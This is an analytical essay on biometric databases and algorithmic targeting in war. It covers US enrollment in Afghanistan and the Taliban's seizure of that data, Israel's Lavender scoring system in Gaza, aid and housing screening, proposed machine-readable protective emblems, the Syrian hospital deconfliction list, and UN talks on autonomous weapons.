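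In April 2011, 475 inmates escaped through a tunnel from a prison in Kandahar. Police and border guards recaptured about 35 of them within days and confirmed their identities using biometric files from an enrollment that Afghan officials had carried out only a month earlier. The files were useful in those cases, but more than nine in ten of the escapees were still free.

It is much less clear how often the software or its operators matched the wrong person. The national security court that tried the Paktika group convicted almost every defendant with a biometric match, compared with about 80% of all defendants. The matches may have been strong evidence, but American advisers trained the judges and defence lawyers, who may have had little basis for challenging a laboratory's findings.

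A fingerprint from a bomb is often partial or smudged, and a search through millions of records can find a very similar print from the wrong person. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose fingerprints were on file from his army service. The authorities held him for two weeks, until Spanish police identified another man. An Afghan farmer in the same position would have had far more trouble proving the mistake. A correct match can also mislead, because the person may have touched a battery or a roll of tape before a bomb-maker bought it.

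Enrollment therefore created a risk for the civilians it was supposed to clear. An innocent man could come up as a false match only if his fingerprints were in the database, and once they were, it could happen in any search. As with YouTube's face search, a larger database also meant more chances of a false match.

### What the Taliban captured

The danger of losing the data was known. In August 2007 Lieutenant Colonel Velliquette, the American officer who managed the programme in Iraq, said its database could "become a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands", according to EPIC's *Iraqi Biometric Identification System*. EPIC, an American privacy group, had already warned the defence secretary of reprisals, together with Privacy International and Human Rights Watch. In 2011 some Afghans told the New York Times that they feared ethnic, tribal or political revenge. Yet the 2011 commander's guide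 did not discuss securing the data on the ground, according to Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people's lives*.

When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they seized some HIIDE biometric devices, current and former American military officials told The Intercept. The central database was out of their reach in West Virginia, but the devices also stored data. How much of it the Taliban could read is unknown, but at least some devices left American possession with readable records. In 2022 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought a used SEEK II, a similar device, online and found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of more than 2,600 people on it, mostly Afghans and Iraqis.

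The Afghan government's own databases were probably a greater danger. They included a national identity system, a criminal database that also covered soldiers and police, and payroll systems for the army, the police and the intelligence service. Brookings, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the personnel database listed each recruit's military specialty, the names of his father, uncles and grandfathers, and the two tribal elders who had vouched for him. After August 2021, the Taliban could use these records to identify people who had served the government, whom it regarded as enemies, and their relatives.

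There is some evidence that the Taliban have used biometrics against such people, including before the takeover. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, local journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that insurgents had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. Nobody has established where the Taliban got the data.

After the takeover, a former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days and took his fingerprints and iris scans. They said they would kill him if the prints confirmed that he had been in the military, but they found no match and let him go. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests that the Taliban may have failed to get into the databases. It also reports that they detained people who had worked on the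 systems, apparently to force them to help. These accounts show that the Taliban tried to use biometrics to identify former soldiers, but they are poor evidence of how often it worked, because a prisoner whose fingerprints matched would have been much less likely to survive to give an interview.

Reprisal killings are much better documented than the methods used to find the victims. The EU asylum agency's *Records of extrajudicial killings and other abuse* cites a New York Times investigation that counted 490 former officials and security personnel killed or forcibly disappeared in the first six months of Taliban rule. Military Times' *Despite Taliban amnesty declaration, killings of US allies persist* (2025) identified 110 more killings of former security personnel since 2023. Survivors described the Taliban using older methods to trace people. The Taliban tortured one former soldier until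 he unlocked his phone, and kept asking him about a colleague, whom they later arrested and killed.

A leaked list of names can put people at risk even without biometric data. After Britain accidentally leaked data about Afghans who had asked to move there, a caseworker compiled the names of 200 people allegedly killed following the leak, according to EUAA's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*. The leaked data was separate from the American enrollment, and the timing of the alleged deaths does not prove that the leak caused them.

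Fear of the databases has done harm even where nobody can show that the Taliban searched them. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reported that a year after the takeover, tens of thousands of former officials, judges, police and activists were still in hiding, afraid that the Taliban would track them through the data. They could change their names or phones but not their irises. One woman never stayed anywhere for more than two weeks.

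The Taliban now run the national identity system. Afghanistan had issued 18.3 million digital identity cards by October 2026, according to *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* (McConvey, 2026). Osborne's conference had discussed such a card in 2010 for uses including identification, voting and banking. The registry is far larger than the American one was in 2011. Millions of Afghans returning from abroad are struggling to enroll because of cost and missing documents.

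The Pentagon also still uses its central database. By May 2026, US Special Operations Command had begun issuing a mobile app that checks fingerprints, faces, voices and irises against it (Terrill, 2026, *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system*). The chief executive of the app's maker, who served in Afghanistan with the Marines, hopes the Marines and the Army will adopt it too.

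## Lavender and the sorting of Gaza's population

In Gaza, the Israeli army went further than fingerprint matching and used software to estimate which residents were fighters, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, for the joint investigation *'Lavender'* (2024). All six had served in the war that followed the 7 October 2023 attack, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240.

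The principle of distinction protects civilians, but the Lavender program searched for people who were not civilians, so in practice a civilian was anyone whose score stayed below the cutoff.

### How Lavender scored people

Before this war, the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could kill at home even if civilians were there. An officer had to confirm the man's rank, find his address and work out when he was home. That was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. It didn't know who most of the junior members were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

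The officers describe a process that ran roughly like this:

1. The army gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The program learned which characteristics they had in common and looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
3. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
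4. Officers chose a cutoff, and anyone above it became a potential target.
5. An officer checked that the target was a man. Other software, including a tool called "Where's Daddy?", then sent an alert when he entered his family's home.

Three people familiar with the tool told the Washington Post that developers built it in 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas's files. Appearing in Hamas's files is much better evidence than the others. People change address when they flee bombing, and one of the officers pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

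Human Rights Watch (2024) found more technical detail in a lecture given in February 2023 by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The lecture described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, in the organisation's view. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with a list of known fighters and a much larger group whose status nobody has established. Some of that larger group are fighters too, so a standard version of the method makes a correction:

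P(fighter | data) = P(on the list | data) / c

In this formula, c is the share of all fighters who are already on the list. Suppose people with a certain pattern of calls have a 10% chance of being on the list. Their chance of being a fighter is 20% if the list contains half of all fighters, and 40% if it contains a quarter. The army would have had to guess c. The correction also assumes that the fighters on the list resemble those who aren't, which is doubtful if Israel mostly knew the senior fighters and was looking for junior ones. It is unclear whether Lavender used this correction.

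The list may have been too broad. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on their data would be more likely to flag other civilians with similar jobs and contacts.

B., a senior officer, said that the army lowered Lavender's cutoff for flagging people on days when it ran short of targets, and that commanders kept shouting for more. At its peak, the system flagged 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more loosely, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

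About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and judged that Lavender had correctly flagged 90% of them. From then on, the officers said, they were to treat its output more or less as an order. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking whether the voice on the phone was male, because the army believed the armed groups had no women. This check could not catch a civilian man flagged by mistake.

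### What a 10% error rate implies

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the true number could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

The error rate near the cutoff can also be much higher than the average. If 5% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were civilians and 16% of the other 17,000 were, the list would still include about 3,700 civilians. Every time the army lowered the cutoff, it probably added names with a higher error rate than the one it had measured. And the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed many people who never fought.

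Lavender looks very accurate by another measure, since the 3,700 people it wrongly flagged were only about 1 in 600 of the residents who were not fighters. Even a low error rate usually produces many mistakes when a system searches a large population for a small group.

None of these figures is a count of deaths. The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, and their accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war.

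The threshold formula requires a judgement about how M, the harm of killing a civilian whom the army has mistaken for a fighter, compares with R, the harm of sparing a fighter. Attacking someone who has a 10% chance of being a civilian makes sense only if M is less than nine times R, and the law of war does not set a ratio between them.

The formula doesn't count the other people in the house. Two officers said that the army allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. At the lower limit, ten strikes could kill 150 bystanders, while the reported error rate implies that about one of the ten targets would be misidentified, so even a classifier that made no errors would have done little to protect civilians under that rule.

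More careful checking was possible. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one officer. At an hour per name, 100 analysts could have reviewed them all in about 46 working days. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two sides' accounts, argues that such tools could help if the army had enough analysts to examine each name properly.

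### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. Their fullest reply is a web page, IDF (2024), which they last updated in October 2026. A shorter statement appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024).

| | The six officers | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores almost every resident | A database that cross-references existing intelligence on operatives |
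| What it produces | A list of people to attack, up to 37,000 long | Information for analysts, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | An independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer and a commander |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike |

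The evidence favours the officers' claim that a scoring tool existed. The IDF said in April 2024 that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but the Unit 8200 lecturer had described a tool "for finding new terrorists", and the Washington Post's sources also described scores. In its longer account, the IDF mainly makes the narrower claim that Lavender does not select targets by itself and cannot be the only basis for a strike.

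It is harder to say who is right about human review. The IDF mostly describe what their rules require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks, so both could be accurate. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems. But six people with direct experience gave broadly the same account, and some of them defended the practice, so the account is hard to dismiss.

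### Records from before the war

Lavender could score people because Israel already held a lot of data about them. The oldest source of that data is the Palestinian population registry. Israel's army counted the residents of Gaza and the West Bank in 1967, soon after occupying both territories, and issued identity numbers. People who were away during the count generally lost the right to live there. In the 1990s, the Oslo agreements made the Palestinian Authority responsible for running the registry day to day, but Israel kept a copy and had the final say over who counted as a resident. Israel kept that control over Gaza after withdrawing its settlers and soldiers in 2005. The registry determined who could live in Gaza and who could apply to leave.

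Neither the IDF nor the officers have published a full list of Lavender's sources, so the registry's part in the scoring is uncertain. The registry would certainly help connect a man to a house, which the officers said the army's systems could do automatically for everyone in Gaza.

Phone surveillance added information on people's contacts and movements. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services after +972 Magazine revealed that the army was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted calls on the company's servers. Human Rights Watch considers Israel's surveillance of everyone in Gaza a violation of the right to privacy, regardless of how the army later used the data.

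Face recognition was most developed in the West Bank. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers there used a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and match them to a database, and that units competed to take the most pictures. In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron. It compared each face with a database of Palestinians and added any face that had no match. These systems helped soldiers control movement and find wanted people.

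Israel had collected most of this data over decades to administer an occupied population and gather intelligence, not to meet the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. A scoring tool was in use by May 2021, during an earlier round of fighting in Gaza. The duty gave the army a lawful-sounding use for records it would have kept anyway.

One tool did use phone data for something closer to protection. In October 2023, after ordering more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, the army tracked over a million mobile phones on a map divided into 620 blocks. The map showed how far each block had emptied, and officers said it informed what they could do there and which weapons they would use. Human Rights Watch objects that phone locations were imprecise and that many people could not charge their phones after Israel cut the power. A building would have looked empty if the family inside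 had dead batteries. The system therefore risked counting people it could not detect as absent, which is dangerous in a place the army is about to bomb.

### Photographs taken during the war

The army also gathered new biometric data after the war began. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a Guardian investigation from November 2026, which cites leaked documents and military sources. Soldiers routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints, including people displaced by airstrikes. A department called Rolling Stone keeps a large database of photographs from Gaza and the West Bank. In early 2024 it uploaded 3.5 million of them to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to use the company's face recognition software.

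The army reportedly used the software to look for hostages and suspected militants. Both are good reasons to identify people at a checkpoint, and looking for militants is also an attempt to separate fighters from civilians. This is the part of the case where the need to tell people apart most plausibly produced new data, though an army hunting for its enemies would have wanted the photographs even if it had no duty to spare anyone else. The IDF told the newspaper that it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what its customers run.

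Face recognition in Gaza sometimes identified civilians as terrorists, according to a New York Times report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Someone wrongly detained at least has a chance to say who he is, unlike someone bombed at home. But according to a classified army database reported on by +972 Magazine, only about one in four of 6,000 people arrested in Gaza were militants. Soldiers arrested people for many reasons, so this is not the software's error rate, but it does suggest that more data did not lead the army to detain only people it had good grounds to suspect.

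### More precision or more targets

The IDF argues that better-organised intelligence makes analysts more precise and less prone to error. In principle this must be right, because an army that knows which man in a street is a commander has less reason to bomb the whole street. The Unit 8200 lecturer said the tool had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another officer thought bombing targets of this kind was more ethical than destroying high-rise buildings for deterrence, as the army had done.

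Human Rights Watch replies that the scores reverse the legal presumption that a person is a civilian, because Lavender flags people whom nobody had suspected, partly for behaviour that is neither illegal nor threatening. It also cites Israeli officers who said their digital tools could produce as many targets in days as had once taken a year. In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts, condemned the use of Lavender and of Gospel, a similar tool for buildings. They linked the AI-driven attacks to increased civilian casualties, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024).

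Whether Lavender widened or narrowed the killing depends on what the army would have done without it. It greatly widened the killing if the army would have kept to a few dozen commanders checked by hand, but may have narrowed it if the alternative was shelling whole neighbourhoods to reach the same fighters. By the officers' account, the army had already decided to target every militant, and the software made this practicable. Tens of thousands of individual strikes on homes would hardly have been possible without the data.

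The officers also said the army chose to strike men at home because its systems could find them most easily there. The same tracking could have helped the army wait until a man was away from his family. RUSI's analyst, who thinks AI could refine targeting, concludes that the army used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

The overall death toll is less direct evidence for the same conclusion. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that in May 2025 a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants as dead, which implied that at least 83% of the Palestinians killed were civilians. Officials had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each militant killed. The database may leave out fighters whom the army could not identify, and the toll covers every kind of attack. Even so, a figure near 83% would be hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed knowledge of Gaza's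 population made the campaign discriminating.

### Screening for food and housing

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American-backed group, began handing out food at a few guarded sites. Israeli officials told Reuters that the arrangement offered a chance to exclude people connected with Hamas, and aid groups briefed on the plans expected that recipients would have to pass facial recognition. Contractors later told the Associated Press that some cameras at the sites used facial recognition, but the company that ran the sites denied gathering intelligence. Consent would have meant little, because hungry people can't easily refuse to show their faces. The foundation closed that November.

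The plans for housing were more explicit. Brown (2026) reported in *United Arab Emirates plans to bankroll first 'planned community' in south Gaza* that blueprints for a community near Rafah, with funding from the United Arab Emirates, would have required residents to submit biometric data to enter. NoonPost's *Selective Housing and Digital Surveillance* (2026) adds that they would have had to pass a security screening. Planning documents from the US-led coordination centre for Gaza, obtained by Drop Site News, included plans for checkpoints and the monitoring of purchases.

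Diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026) that American officials had hoped such housing would draw people out of areas held by Hamas and leave the group without a civilian population. That is a military aim as well as a humanitarian one. The Jerusalem Post noted that only about 20,000 of Gaza's roughly two million Palestinians were thought to be living in the Israeli-held part, so most residents would have had to move there.

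By July 2026 the project had become a "humanitarian zone" under the Board of Peace, the body President Trump set up to oversee Gaza's transition. Naharnet's *Trump's Board of Peace planning pilot 'humanitarian zone' in south Gaza* (2026), an AFP report, quotes a board official as saying that a Palestinian committee would screen people with help from an international force. The Israeli military would have no part in it, according to the official, who also said unarmed civilians could come and go freely but did not mention biometrics.

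Israel's cabinet approved the pilot that month, with one minister opposed, according to *Cabinet approves Board of Peace entry into Gaza, starting in Rafah* (Eichner, 2026). i24NEWS's *Netanyahu, Katz quietly approve reconstruction work in "Green Rafah"* (2026) reported that the government was not allowing any temporary housing before November. But Egyptian contractors had entered by the end of September, according to Israel National News' *Despite ceasefire violations* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan* reported that in early December Israel approved the deployment of the international force. No report had described anyone moving in or giving biometric data to do so.

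Diplomats and aid workers told AFP that gathering civilians into controlled areas could amount to forced displacement. Muhammad Shehada, a researcher at the European Council on Foreign Relations, feared that the zone would leave the Israeli military less constrained in the rest of Gaza. A family that stays outside the zone has the same civilian status in law as one that passes the screening, but soldiers who know that vetted civilians live in Rafah may start to question whether people living elsewhere are civilians.

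The data needed to screen the zone's residents depends on whom the screening is meant to exclude. The board official said that screening would keep out both armed people and militants. A search at the gate can find weapons without recording names, but recognising an unarmed militant requires a list of militants, which the committee would probably have to get from Israeli intelligence. A man whom Lavender had wrongly flagged could then be shut out of the zone, with no way to see or correct the record.

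## Marking protected people and places so that weapons can recognise them

Armies agreed on a way to mark protected people long before they used software like Lavender to look for fighters. Since 1864, a red cross on a white background has marked hospitals, ambulances and medics that attackers must spare. The sign protects everyone in an ambulance without identifying them, but only if the attacker sees it. A missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away may have no operator watching the target, and its radar can't detect a painted cross.

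*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), written at German military institutions in Hamburg, proposes signals that weapons could detect automatically. It shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics. The main visible difference is the small red crosses on the medics' vehicle, which a weapon that uses heat or radar might miss. The paper presents designs but no test results.

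### A hospital that signals to the weapon

The design for hospitals and other fixed sites works like this:

1. The hospital constantly sends out a radar signal that contains its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon picks up the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether it lists a protected site at that position, and whether the code is genuine.
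4. The weapon sends a radio signal to an electronic tag in the building and waits for the tag to reply.
5. After the reply, the weapon abandons the attack and steers away.

A missile could exchange signals with the hospital up to 30 seconds before it arrived. Hinck and colleagues suggest that staff could use the warning to evacuate, though few intensive care patients could be moved in 30 seconds.

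Every protected site would need transmitters, and every weapon would need the right sensors and a link to the database. Armies would have to refit older weapons or retire them. Under the proposal, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prevent forgery by issuing digital certificates like those that browsers use to check websites. The ICRC could revoke the certificate of a site that misused it, or all the certificates of a side that cheated. The registry would list buildings and contain no information about patients.

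An enemy could jam the hospital's signal, or a power cut might stop it. A weapon that receives no signal continues its attack, so the default in cases of doubt is to attack. If the weapon can't reach the database, it could refer the decision to a human operator, but the delay would give the other side time to shoot it down.

That makes a false signal valuable. A red cross painted on an ammunition store may make a pilot hesitate, but a false signal that passed the checks would stop every weapon that followed the rules. It would also be harder to expose, because nobody can photograph a radio signal and the army whose drone turned away might never learn that the signal was false. An army could also ignore genuine signals. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), an earlier version of the proposal, notes that an army could disable the feature and blame a software failure.

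The design could still prevent accidents. In 2015 American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, although the organisation had shared the hospital's coordinates. An automatic check at the moment of firing doesn't depend on someone passing the coordinates to the crew.

### Tagging guns instead of people

A medic on foot can't carry a radar transmitter, and a wounded soldier has no fixed position to put in a database. For people on the move, Hinck and colleagues would instead attach a radio tag to every handheld weapon, and an attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. Civilians would not have to carry, register or prove anything, which fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian.

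Every gun manufacturer would have to fit tags that work on one international frequency, and all existing guns would need them too. Battery-powered tags can have a range of hundreds of metres, sometimes several kilometres, but walls and other radio signals can block their signals. When many tags reply at once, the scanner may fail to tell them apart.

Even if the tags worked perfectly, carrying a gun is not the same as being a lawful target:

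| Person | Treatment under the tag scheme | Status under the law of war |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a tagged rifle | Possible target | Possible target |
| Fighter who has removed the tag | Protected | Possible target |
| Army driver without a gun | Protected | Possible target |
| Farmer with a tagged rifle | Possible target | Protected |
| Medic with a tagged pistol for self-defence | Possible target | Protected |
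| Badly wounded soldier lying on a tagged rifle | Possible target | Protected |

Hinck and colleagues don't discuss armed civilians. Exempting hunting rifles and other privately owned guns would protect a farmer who carries one, but fighters could then use those guns too. For wounded soldiers, they suggest software that learns from the tags' changing positions how injured or surrendering people move. The idea comes from a study that used tags to detect unusual behaviour among elderly people at home. But a soldier lying in ambush may move much like a wounded one.

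The scheme also gives each army a reason to cheat. If enemy weapons spare anyone without a tag, soldiers become safer by removing theirs. The enemy will soon notice that untagged people are shooting and reprogram its weapons to stop sparing them. Civilians, who never had tags, would then lose their protection.

An honest army would also risk the enemy using the tags to find its soldiers. Hinck and colleagues doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to find than existing technology does, and propose an agreement not to use the tags that way. But an army seems unlikely to trust an enemy's promise enough to put transmitters on its infantry. Hinck and colleagues also warn that the new emblem could allow constant surveillance of soldiers and civilians.

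### Codes on buildings and an emblem for computers

Guha and Galliott (2021), in *Interpreting the Signs*, propose a simpler scheme for buildings. The United Nations would issue each protected site a large QR code and record the site on a ledger shared among its member states. When an aircraft or drone scanned the code, a lock would stop it from firing at the site or within a surrounding margin that allows for blast and inaccuracy. The lock would release as soon as the aircraft or drone aimed elsewhere.

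Both the military and the site would record each scan on the ledger. An army that bombed a hospital after scanning it could not plausibly claim ignorance. But the record would also show other governments where an army has been looking, which a commander planning an attack would want to keep secret. Smoke, rubble or a collapsed wall could also hide the code. And the plan assumes that the warring parties are states, which leaves out the armed groups in many recent wars.

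The ICRC has been working on a digital emblem since 2020. It would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations so that military hackers could recognise and spare them (ICRC, *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, 2026). SecurityWeek reported concerns that the emblem would point attackers to "soft targets" and that hackers would falsely claim protection. The ICRC concluded that the advantages outweighed the risks.

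The emblem is still in development. A working group at the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, plans to define the emblem's uses first, then its architecture, and finally a way to find and check emblems through the system that matches internet names to addresses. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a working draft from January, sets out a detailed design. The project's second phase began on 9 July with support from Switzerland, Microsoft and the Saudi government, among others (Order of Malta, *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II*, 2026). The UN's telecommunications agency is due to produce a related technical report in January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*). The ICRC is also consulting states on how to fit the emblem into the law of war (ICRC, *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*).

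### The list of hospitals in Syria

The UN has already tried giving armies a list of protected sites. In 2014 its humanitarian office, OCHA, set up a "deconfliction" scheme in Syria. Hospitals, schools and aid groups could volunteer their coordinates, and OCHA would pass them to the American-led coalition, Turkey and Russia. OCHA didn't send them directly to the Syrian government because it expected Russia, the government's ally, to pass them on. It sent nothing to the armed opposition.

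After attacks on listed sites, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a board of inquiry in 2019 to examine seven incidents in northwest Syria. The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020) reported that the board found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible for four of them, which involved a school, a health centre, a surgical hospital and a child protection centre. Guterres said the warring parties had failed in their duty to avoid attacking listed sites, according to UN News (2020).

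Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces much of the board's summary. OCHA sent Russia accurate coordinates for the Rakaya health centre in January 2019. On 1 May, a barrel bomb landed about 100 metres away. Two days later, an explosion about 15 metres away destroyed the guard room and put the centre out of service. OCHA had also sent Russia accurate coordinates for the child protection centre in Ariha, ten months before an airstrike hit about 50 metres from it. Another airstrike the next day hit two or three metres from its front wall.

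The Syrian government had claimed that terrorist groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib province, so none was still a civilian site. The board received no information supporting this claim about Rakaya, and found that staff were providing health care there at the time. Putting a hospital on a list doesn't settle such a dispute, because the hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy.

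In another incident, projectiles hit a Palestinian refugee camp near Aleppo and killed 11 people, five of them children. The board thought armed opposition groups or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham were probably responsible. OCHA had sent the camp's coordinates only to the coalition and Turkey. The board found no sign that the opposition had received them, so listing the camp probably could not have prevented the attack.

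Guha and Galliott say the board's report made it evident that warring parties could use the list to choose targets. This is a reasonable fear, but the board didn't establish that anyone had done so, and it couldn't tell whether the Syrian government had received the coordinates. Attacks on health care had begun before the list existed. *Exploring relationships between conflict intensity, forced displacement, and healthcare attacks* reports that Physicians for Human Rights counted 604 attacks between 2011 and March 2024. Because the board looked only at sites that had been hit, we can't tell from its findings whether joining the list made a hospital safer or less safe.

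Whether a hospital should join depends on who might attack it. Suppose an army that wants to obey the law has a 5% chance of hitting an unlisted hospital by accident, and the list removes that risk. Suppose also that an army that wants to destroy hospitals is 20 percentage points more likely to hit a listed one, because it knows where to aim. If h is the chance that the army is of the second kind, joining reduces the total risk when

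(1 − h) × 5% > h × 20%,

which means when h is below 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same list could help in one war and do harm in another. Guha and Galliott's ledger has the same weakness, since it would send the coordinates to every government in the UN, in a format that armies at war could load into their targeting systems.

The board recommended that OCHA notify all parties directly, unless an organisation objected for security reasons, and consistently ask them to acknowledge the information. It also suggested a more modest name for the scheme, the "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism". OCHA had warned against treating the scheme as a "protection tool", although its own guidance said the scheme was designed to protect people and buildings. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre complained that the inquiry had overlooked the UN's failures.

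The Syrian scheme is good evidence that a protective rule can produce a registry. The duty to spare hospitals predated the scheme, OCHA cited it as the reason for exchanging the data, and OCHA would have had little other reason to send hospitals' coordinates to air forces. But the scheme wasn't built for AI, it listed places rather than people, and the organisations running those places chose to join.

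### Weapons that recognise surrender and injury

An attacker can also try to recognise protected people without asking them to send a signal. Galliott and Scholz proposed in 2018 that weapons carry simple built-in software that stops an attack when it detects a protected symbol, a protected location or a sign of surrender. The human operator would still choose the target, and the software could only block the attack.

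Recognising symbols is the easier part of the task. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which standard image-recognition software picked out the markings on tents and trucks in a picture of a mobile military hospital. A test on one picture is little evidence of how such software would perform in smoke or at night. Guha and Galliott later objected that both this proposal and the one for a built-in block, which Galliott had helped write, lacked operational detail.

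Most protected people wear no symbol. Hinck and colleagues propose training software to infer a person's state from posture, injuries and body temperature, using ordinary and infrared cameras. They call this a shift of responsibility "from the non-combatants to the attackers". The training images could come from drone footage, films and video games. Anyone the software didn't recognise as a combatant would count as protected, which is the opposite of the hospital signal's default. Unlike Lavender, it would classify people by what they were doing at that moment, so it would need no records of their phones or addresses.

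Software that recognises protected soldiers would still make mistakes. Suppose a weapon detects 1,000 soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering or badly wounded. The software recognises 95% of those 20 and wrongly classifies 2% of the other 980 as protected. The weapon then spares 19 protected soldiers and about 20 who can still fight, and it attacks one soldier it should have spared. A commander who sees that about half of the spared soldiers could still fight may demand a stricter setting, which would miss more people trying to surrender.

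Soldiers could also learn which postures the software classifies as harmless and imitate them. An enemy who could tamper with the training images might cause the software to ignore certain people. Drones have limited computing power, so the most accurate model may not fit on one. Given these problems, the software is a poor reason to allow a weapon to make an attack that would otherwise be forbidden. It could still save lives as an extra check on an attack that a person has already ordered, even if it often failed.

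### Keeping machines from targeting people

The ICRC would avoid most of this sorting. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets without further human intervention, if they target people or if nobody can adequately predict their effects. It also recommended limits on the rest, such as using them only against military objects and where no civilians are present.

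Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British non-profit, describes the judgements the law requires of an attacker. An attacker must work out whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, and must spare soldiers once they fall unconscious, are too badly hurt to defend themselves or clearly express an intention to surrender. No tag or database can keep up with changes like these. Under the ICRC's ban, a machine would not need to track them, because it would not target anyone.

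Even under a ban, machines would still have to recognise some protected people and objects. A weapon that targets armoured vehicles has to tell the medics' vehicle from the engineers', and it may kill people standing nearby. The ban also wouldn't necessarily cover Lavender, since officers approved the targets, however briefly. A ban would disadvantage an army that could have used autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers with few civilians around. It would also harm civilians if human soldiers turn out to make more mistakes than the machines would have.

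In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that the principle of distinction requires the people who use a weapon to distinguish combatants from civilians. He thinks critics misread the principle when they object that autonomous weapons can't reliably do this, and he argues that reliability is not one simple measure. An artillery shell can't recognise anybody, but a crew can use it lawfully by choosing where and when to fire. On this view, a commander could send an autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians into an area with no civilians in it.

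Wood seems right about who has the duty, and this weakens the case for putting beacons and tags on everything. But the commander then has to know that the area is empty. The Israeli army tried to check this in northern Gaza by tracking phones, which risked missing families whose batteries had died. Wood's argument is also weaker the longer a weapon operates by itself, because a drone that searches for hours, unlike a shell that lands within minutes, may meet a family returning home or a soldier who has decided to surrender since the launch.

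### The UN talks after November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. Before its review conference in November 2026, the relevant committee's chair, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft treaty by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

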